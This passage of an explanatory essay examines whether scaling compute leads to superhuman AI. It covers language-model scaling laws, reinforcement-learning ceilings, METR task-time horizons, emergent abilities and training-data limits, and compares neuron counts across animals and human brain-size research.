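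If the barrier is real, AI would have to form its ideas from sensor data and test them by experiment, and experiments often can't be hurried. Tom Zahavy of DeepMind, whose paper IT之家 mentions, thinks LLMs can't make the leaps that human geniuses make, and would need practice in simulated worlds to develop physical intuition. Even then, according to the DeepMind report, the argument about running a million fast copies of an AI could still apply.

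### How the predictions have held up

Most of the flaws that people used to list in neural networks are gone. Branwen wrote in 2024 that hardly any of deep learning's problems from ten years earlier remained, apart from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make serious errors.

The clearest recent failure is the prediction that LLMs would never get beyond the limits of human knowledge. Byrnes expected them to remain research aids, much like a search engine, and doubted they would ever become independent researchers. But in 2026 a Claude model found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, and AI systems settled several famous conjectures.

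LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he says the "mere manipulation of symbols" is the basis of reasoning (quoted in Gamble, *AI for the Real World*). Sutton had already made a similar exception for mathematics in 2025, arguing that its rules are known in advance. The exception is reasonable but large. Much of AI research is code and mathematics, so LLMs might help find the design that replaces them. Byrnes doubts that they will, but says that if they did, it wouldn't much change what he expects to happen afterwards.

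Continual learning remains unsolved. The coding tool Cursor comes closest, since its makers regularly update the model that suggests the next lines of code. But Javed says they have to pool data from many users for each update, so no single user can teach the model something new. An LLM can use what someone tells it during a conversation, and developers can store notes for it to read later. That is enough for a lot of office work, but the model has to reread the notes each time rather than learning the job.

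LLMs have a mixed record at learning from few examples. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 150,000 years to read a training set of 20 trillion words, so LLMs clearly need far more text than people do to become fluent. Once trained, though, they often learn quickly. Branwen cites an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book, and thinks networks are about as efficient as people in narrow comparisons like this. The weakness is therefore mostly in initial training. Developers can train a model once and copy it, so this weakness limits LLMs less than it would limit an animal.

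The critics' case has held up best in the physical world. LeCun's household robot still doesn't exist, and a teenager still learns to drive with far less practice than a machine. Byrnes also predicts that no LLM will ever start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year without human help, though hardly any person could do that alone.

It may also become hard to say what counts as an LLM. The DeepMind report describes broad agreement that current methods are not enough for human-level AI, and researchers are already trying to add longer memory, continual learning and world models. Byrnes writes that LLMs won't reach superintelligence with any such additions, "not soon, not ever", but others who call LLMs a dead end have been less definite. If an LLM with a world model and continual learning reached human level, LeCun and Sutton could fairly say that it needed the parts they had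 asked for, while its builders could say that they hadn't needed to start over.

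## What measurements of scaling in AI systems show

Since 2020, researchers have trained thousands of models of different sizes and recorded how performance changes with compute. These experiments directly test whether more hardware keeps helping, at least for the designs tried so far. The results are surprisingly regular, but people draw opposite conclusions from them, mainly because they measure improvement in different units.

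### The first scaling laws

If a language model gave probability *p* to the token that came next in a text, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*). The loss is 0 if *p* was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Researchers average the loss over text the model hasn't seen.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this average depends on scale. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's LLMs, with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For compute, the formula was

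loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). The exponents for model size and data were slightly larger.

| Input | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | −0.050 | 11% lower loss | 1,000,000 times |
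| Parameters | −0.076 | 16% lower loss | 9,000 times |
| Data | −0.095 | 20% lower loss | 1,500 times |

The figures for parameters assume plenty of data, and the figures for data assume a large enough model.

The curve had no stalls or jumps, even though the largest model was about two million times the size of the smallest. Making a network much wider and shallower while keeping its size the same changed the loss by no more than a few percent. This is some evidence against the view that design sets the limit, although nearly all these networks shared one basic design. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of their range, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

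### A floor under the loss

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is irreducible error, because even an ideal predictor can't be sure which word a writer will choose. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little data.

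Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow equally fast. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a wide range of tests using the same compute. Gopher had four times the parameters and was trained on a quarter of the data. The 2020 law had described the overall trend well but was a poor guide to how developers should divide compute between model size and data.

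The 2022 formula had mistakes too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it gives

loss = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

On this fit, about 92% of Chinchilla's loss was unavoidable. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need a hundred times the compute, and its loss would be about 1.886. That is only 4% lower than Chinchilla's, but it removes more than half of the avoidable part. Halving the avoidable part takes about 50 times the compute, while halving the whole loss under the 2020 law takes a million times.

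The floor limits how well a model can predict text, and nobody knows what a model at the floor could do. Patel thinks it would be smart enough to automate most cognitive work. This is plausible, because predicting the last lines of a proof requires following the proof. But it's a guess about models far better than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argues that people have misread these curves, which look impressive because both axes are logarithmic. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed rose that steeply, and Ord calls the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute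 of GPT-3.

Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but the next improvement still multiplies the compute required by as much as before.

The usual reply is that small drops in loss have brought large gains in ability. Under the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 19%. Yet GPT-3 wrote much better text than GPT-2 and seemed to grasp concepts that GPT-2 had missed. Branwen argues that the last fractions of a bit contain most of what we call reasoning, which would explain the improvement. Ord accepts that ability has risen impressively over time and that its practical value may scale much better than the loss does, but he objects to how much compute the gains require.

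Developers have so far managed the increases in compute that this requires. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors: 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from better algorithms. At their rounded total of ten times a year, a millionfold increase takes six years. If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at these rates, growth would slow rather than stop, and the same increase would take about nine years.

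The scaling laws themselves imply diminishing returns on the usual measures, so the short post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* suggests keeping the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, the record up to GPT-4 was good. Patel quotes OpenAI's report that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

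Ord also concludes that a more efficient design must be possible, because people learn from far less data than LLMs do, and that if someone found one, developers could immediately run it on data centres they had built for LLMs. This resembles Byrnes's prediction of a stall and then a jump.

### Reinforcement learning has ceilings

After text prediction, developers train LLMs further with reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on this, mostly with maths problems that a program can mark. The share of problems solved followed an S-curve:

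score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling and C is the compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1. It scores 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times that compute and just under 60% at a hundred times.

When the team fitted one of these curves to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, the second half followed it closely. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise numbers in the last step of the network's calculation raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Several other popular improvements only helped models reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that led at small scale fell behind at large scale.

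A plateau in one training run is weak evidence of a limit on AI, since a small change of method may remove the plateau. But the plateau does support a narrower version of the design argument, because more hours of the old method would never have got past 52%.

The sceptic in Patel's debate said in 2023 that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. One test compares how often a model succeeds on its first attempt with how many problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, its average success rate on a first attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of them.

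Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though it might have appeared with more attempts. The sceptic seems to be right in many cases but not all, though these were fairly small models with short training runs.

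### Longer thinking

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on hard school mathematics against the compute used for reasoning. The points lay near a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much recent models improved when they had much larger token budgets than usual and could submit answers repeatedly. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

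| Test | Token budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

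TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the budget barely rose, though such a small increase is a poor basis for a trend. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems. Even so, the tests differ greatly. Every model had stopped improving on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens, while all ten models in a set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models also got more from extra thinking. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Training therefore seems to determine how much test-time compute a model can use. In *Parcae* (2026), a network that passes its work through the same layers repeatedly stopped benefiting from extra passes at around the number used in training. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that gains level off at a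 point that depends on the task, and that no amount of thinking lets a model solve a problem beyond its ability.

Repeated attempts help much more when a model can check its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model found out whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't.

### How long a task an AI can finish

Percentage scores stop being useful as models approach 100%. The nonprofit METR instead measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to an AI's success rate as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

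A 50% chance of success isn't good enough for most jobs. METR (2026) also gives a formula for the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only one hour.

The 50% horizon has grown exponentially. The newsletter Understanding AI lists it as 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days from GPT-2 onwards.

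By then, METR was warning that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that long. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Despite this difference, horizons are growing exponentially on both sets.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold a year, about the same as the DeepMind estimate for effective compute. On this measure, horizons have recently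 grown roughly in proportion to effective compute, though both numbers are rough.

These measurements also apply mainly to tasks that a program can score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An AI that can work alone for a week on a well-defined program may still be poor at deciding which projects are worth that time.

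Genewein and colleagues favour extrapolating from an index that combines many benchmarks, because no single test covers the whole range of models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index, AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), but METR wasn't sure why. The significance of the acceleration also depends on whether equal gains in points reflect equal gains in capability.

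### One record, three shapes

The length of task an AI can complete rises quickly partly because small gains in accuracy add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of a 500-step plan that fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps. At 99.9%, less than one percentage point above where it started, the task can be about 693 steps, or ten times as long.

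The same progress can therefore seem to slow down or speed up. Suppose an AI halves its errors every year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps it gets right | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Steps before even odds of failure | 7 | 14 | 27 | 55 |
| Doublings of task length since year 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25; task length rises by 7 steps, then 14, then 28; and the last row follows a straight line. A critic can therefore cite accuracy to argue that progress is slowing to a stop, while someone else can cite task length to argue that it is accelerating.

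Ord argues that, for AI progress in general, one reasonable measure can show accelerating returns while another shows diminishing ones. He adds that a measure like task length could go to infinity, when accuracy reached 100%, without anything extraordinary happening. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea.

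The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early exponential growth may have been easy to achieve for this reason.

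Task length is more informative than loss about whether AI will outmatch people, because it concerns work that someone might want done. But it can't show how far an AI has surpassed human ability, because it is measured in human working time, which doesn't exist for a problem that no person could solve.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some skills can improve abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. The 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* described tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. If such jumps were common, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability without warning.

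A 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark answers, for example by giving credit for a ten-digit answer only if all ten digits are right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

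If a test marks a long numerical answer correct only when every digit is right, a model whose accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50% to 80% still seems to fail almost completely, and then its score rises sharply. Marking each digit separately would have shown the improvement earlier.

This explanation is convincing about prediction, since researchers can track the quantity that changes smoothly. It is less reassuring about consequences, because in some work usefulness really does jump suddenly even if the underlying skill grew gradually. A program that is 95% correct may not run at all, and an attacker who completes nine of ten steps hasn't broken in.

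Later measurements mostly show AI capabilities rising smoothly with compute, though the rise can still be fast. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. Using only the older models, they fitted an S-curve to the best scores attainable at each level of compute used for text-prediction training. The curve predicted newer models' best scores with an error below 2% on four of six tests. In mathematical reasoning, newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same compute, so better methods were raising the limit.

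Progress that follows a predictable S-curve can still leave little time to react. On Dearnaley's figures, scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% in about a year at the current growth of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues also mention cases in which simple scaling laws break down, and on a few tests larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Average performance over many tasks improves much more smoothly than any particular skill.

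### Running out of text

All these curves assume that developers can keep supplying enough training data. If parameters and data should grow equally fast, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with a trillion parameters should ideally train on about 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. The largest LLMs already use about the smaller amount, which LeCun estimates is nearly all the public text online. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the ideal amount of text would double every year, faster than the internet's supply of good writing grows.

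In 2023, Patel's sceptic used this to estimate that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 calculations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. He thought that more efficient learning, reusing text, and adding pictures and video would each help a little, but not nearly enough.

The sceptic's forecast overestimated how much computation it takes to train an AI that can write a paper. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. Even after nearly four years of growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs would use less than a ten-millionth of the sceptic's figure.

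The believer in Patel's debate described a way around the shortage of training data: reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Patel later suggested to Sutton. It can start once a model solves a hard problem even one time in a hundred. The model then produces its own training material and needs much less data from the internet. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

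But this method needs some way to tell which attempts succeeded. Proof checkers and software tests do that easily. Nothing comparable exists for choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument, the kinds of task on which METR's latest results were weakest. Ord thinks performance in such fields might level off even with unlimited compute, at least with current designs and training. The shortage of reliable feedback may be more serious than the shortage of text, which has so far been less of a problem than people feared in 2023.

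## What animal and human brains show about size and ability

Measurements of AI systems cover only a few years and a few designs. Brains vary far more, from half a gram in a mouse to several kilograms in a whale. Humans, who can do physics, evolved from small mammals. If the gain in ability came mainly from adding neurons, it would lend a lot of support to the claim that more computing power can turn a rat-level AI into a godlike superintelligence.

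For a long time nobody knew how many neurons most brains contain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel changed this with a method that she and Roberto Lent published in 2005. They break up brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain whole, stir the liquid until it is uniform, and count the nuclei in a few drops. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons distinguishes them from those of other cells.

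| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 2 g | 200 million | 31 million |
| Raven (crow family) | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 450 g | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | no count | 37 billion, or perhaps 3 billion |

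The chimpanzee's total is a prediction based on its brain size. The raven's second figure, from Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), is for the pallium, which in birds does a similar job to the cortex in mammals.

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has a third as many neurons as ours. They suggest that the elephant uses the extra neurons in its cerebellum for its trunk or for very low-pitched calls.

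The pilot whale is harder to explain. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used microscope samples from ten brains to estimate that it has 37.2 billion cortical neurons, about twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues think such estimates are far too high. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), they used the detergent method on one minke whale and counted 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where an earlier microscope study had estimated 12.8 billion. They predict about 3 billion for a close relative of the long-finned pilot whale.

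They attribute the fourfold gap to sparse sampling, because the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But a random sample of 200 cells has an error of only about 7%, so chance can't explain a gap that large, and one of the methods probably has a systematic error. The two methods roughly agree on the minke's other brain cells, which supports the newer one. Nobody has yet used the newer method on a pilot whale. If pilot whales do have 37 billion cortical neurons, the number of these neurons can't explain why people are more capable.

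### A rat's brain at human scale

Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so brain mass grows much faster than the number of neurons. Primate neurons stay about the same size as the brain grows. Herculano-Houzel (2009) calculates in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain 35 times as heavy but a primate brain only 11 times as heavy.

By this rule, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kg, nearly four times as much as a blue whale's brain. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human brain would have only 12 billion neurons, including 2 billion in the cortex, about as many as in a rhesus monkey's cortex. A typical primate brain of our size should have 93 billion neurons, close to the 86 billion that humans have. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

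Evolution didn't produce humans by scaling up a rat. The closest animal to a scaled-up rat is the capybara, a giant South American rodent whose 75-gram brain has 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain and behaves far more flexibly.

Rodent brains support a mild version of the argument that design sets the limit. In their layout, each extra neuron adds more brain mass than the last, but this doesn't cap the number of neurons. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh about 35 kg, which is impractical for an animal to carry and feed, but many computers weigh more. Nobody knows whether such a brain would think like a person or only like a rat with an excellent memory.

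A human brain has about 430 times as many neurons as a rat's. Suppose developers increased an AI system's size and training data by that same factor, scaling the two equally as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for language models. Training would take about 185,000 times as much compute (430²), or a little over five orders of magnitude. Effective compute has been growing by about that much every five years. The gap between rat and human therefore looks manageable if size and training are enough to close it.

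"Scaled-up" describes the number of cells, though, and gives little information about how they connect. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) notes that columns of neurons are wider in parts of the human prefrontal cortex than in other primates. A few changes of that kind could matter a great deal, and a neuron count would not show them.

### Animals with more neurons

Species with larger brains mostly do better in comparisons of mental ability. Herculano-Houzel cites an analysis by Deaner and colleagues (2007) in which absolute brain size predicted the mental abilities of non-human primates better than brain size relative to the body. MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals from 36 species two tests of self-control. One test required reaching around a clear tube for food instead of bumping into it. Absolute brain size again predicted performance best.

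Birds are a useful check because their brains are small and have a different layout. In *Neurons And Intelligence*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts that asked people to rate the intelligence of animal behaviours without telling them which animal did what. They rated birds about as highly as primates with similar numbers of neurons. Alexander concluded that an AI that worked like an animal brain might gain ability roughly in proportion to its computing power. But ratings of behaviour are a crude measure, and the survey could not show whether twice the neurons make an animal twice as clever.

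Neuron counts explain broad differences between groups of animals much better than they predict how a particular species will do on a particular task. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that the brown bear has about 250 million cortical neurons, the same as a house cat, in a cortex nearly ten times as heavy. Yet when Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave food in latched boxes to 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species, bears opened the boxes more often than any other family, though their strong paws may have helped.

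### Larger and smaller human brains

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 148 samples with more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test in 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a British health database. Volume therefore accounts for about 4% to 6% of the variation in scores.

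At a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average has an expected IQ 3.6 points higher. If every further 10% added the same amount, doubling the brain would add about 26 points and a tenfold increase would add about 87. The tenfold figure is within Dearnaley's range of 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, but that may be a coincidence, because no human brain is anywhere near ten times the average size.

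The correlation also doesn't prove that larger brains cause higher scores. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, might increase both. Comparing siblings removes many such influences. Schoenemann and colleagues (2000) found no significant link within families, but their sample was small. Lee and colleagues (2019), using data on 1,022 people, found a within-family correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error.

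Brain size could have a large effect on test scores even if the two are only weakly correlated, because people's brains differ little in volume, while their genes, health and education differ in many ways that affect scores. Volume is also a poor guide to the number of neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of cortical neurons varies by a factor of two or more between individuals, and Herculano-Houzel's preliminary data on rats of the same age showed no link between brain size and number of neurons. The human data therefore give little reason to think a much larger brain would be useless, but they are a poor basis for estimating what it would add.

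### From the mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people overestimate the differences between human minds. On any objective scale, he thinks, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point and the mouse is very far below both, though we tend to picture the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein as about equally far apart. If he is right, Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

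The neuron counts support Yudkowsky if ratios matter more than absolute differences. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a person has over a thousand times as many, while two people rarely differ by more than a factor of two or three. But the absolute differences between people can be large. One of the studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found between 10 and 25 billion cortical neurons in different people, a difference more than twice the number in a chimpanzee's whole cortex.

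Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, looked at how long machines had taken to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and she found similarly slow progress in many other fields. Language models have often crossed that range much faster.

| Field | Near the bottom of the human range | Near or beyond the top | Time |
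|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1950s: programs play complete games badly | 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | About 40 years |
| Go | 1997: a program beats an 11-year-old, with a large head start | 2016: AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol | 19 years |
| Mathematics | 2020: GPT-3 gets 29% of two-digit multiplications right | November 2026: Anthropic releases an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis | 6 years |
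| Programming contests | May 2024: GPT-4o ranks above 11% of entrants | December 2024: o3 ranks above 99.8% | 7 months |

The last row overstates the speed, because even weak entrants in programming contests are far better than most people. Counting from around 2021, when models could first write simple programs, the progress took a few years, which is still far faster than in chess.

The contrast is clearer when these times are converted to compute. If hardware doubled in power every two years, chess programs used about a millionfold increase, or six orders of magnitude, to cross the human range. At the current growth of effective compute, seven months adds little more than half an order of magnitude. OpenAI also changed its methods between GPT-4o and o3, training the model to reason at length. The width of the human range, measured in compute, therefore depends heavily on how a machine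 does the task. One of Alexander's readers attributed the slow progress in chess to the early programs' brute-force search, which good human players avoid by learning which moves to ignore.

### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander considered several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's evidence. Grace herself suggested that harmful mutations create much of the variation between people. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them only slowly. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but you can't learn from that how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. People could therefore differ a lot in ability even if their brains share nearly the same design. Alexander thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, because a mouse should still be much further from an average person than that person is from Einstein.

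Another possibility is that human brains are powerful but we can barely use that power for modern tasks. Catching a ball takes difficult calculations, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child who has an expensive gaming computer that runs only Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A bad chess player may be using a tiny part of the brain's capacity, and a grandmaster much more of it. The range of human chess ability would then be wide because its lower end is close to the worst possible play.

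Alexander objected that driving relies on sight and movement, which brains evolved to handle, yet in 2017 driverless cars seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. Since then, Waymo's driverless taxis have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, though they work only in areas the company has prepared. Machines took well over a decade to drive this well, which suggests that the range of human ability can be wide even for tasks that suit our brains.

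Machines may also seem to spend a long time at human level because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A driverless car never gets distracted but may handle ice badly. Alexander found it odd that these strengths and weaknesses so often average out within the human range. A reader pointed out that people hold contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance, so nobody competes against a spreadsheet. This seems right, so Grace's examples probably overstate how long machines usually spend at human level.

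Finally, the human range may really be enormous. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the scale would then lie within the human range, so AI improving at a steady rate would take a long time to cross it. But evolution would also have produced a huge increase in intelligence in very little time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

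These explanations can all be partly true, but they support different predictions. If mutations explain most human differences, Einstein shows what the human brain can do with fewer harmful mutations, but not what a better design could do. If brains waste most of their capacity when doing modern tasks, a machine built for those tasks could far surpass the best people without much more hardware than a brain.

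### What experts have learned

Practice also widens the human range. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala uses research on expertise to examine how far AI could exceed us. In this research, experts differ from novices mainly in their mental representations, the learned patterns they use to recognise what matters in a situation and predict what is likely to happen next. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. In an unusual rescue, the firefighter imagines attaching a harness in different places and rejects those that would injure the person being rescued.

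People build such representations only where they get reliable feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters become very good at their work, but experienced stockbrokers and parole officers do not. Two people with equally good brains can therefore differ greatly in chess skill but be about equally good at picking stocks.

Sotala divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations, and he expects AI to surpass people at both. He cites a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead as accurately as other participants did 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They succeeded largely by breaking questions into parts and weighing more factors, and a machine could weigh even more. Sotala concludes that prediction has limits, but that they are well above human level.

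He also thinks that AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks. His evidence supports this less well because, according to the research he relies on, expertise depends on feedback. Copies of an AI can share what each one learns, which speeds up learning wherever many attempts can run at once. But having more copies doesn't make some feedback arrive any sooner, such as the result of next year's election.

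### Why brains stopped growing

Evolution enlarged the brains of our ancestors for millions of years and then more or less stopped. That would weaken the case for scaling AI if the reason was that extra neurons had become nearly useless, but not if it was that bodies couldn't support larger brains, since a data centre wouldn't have that limit.

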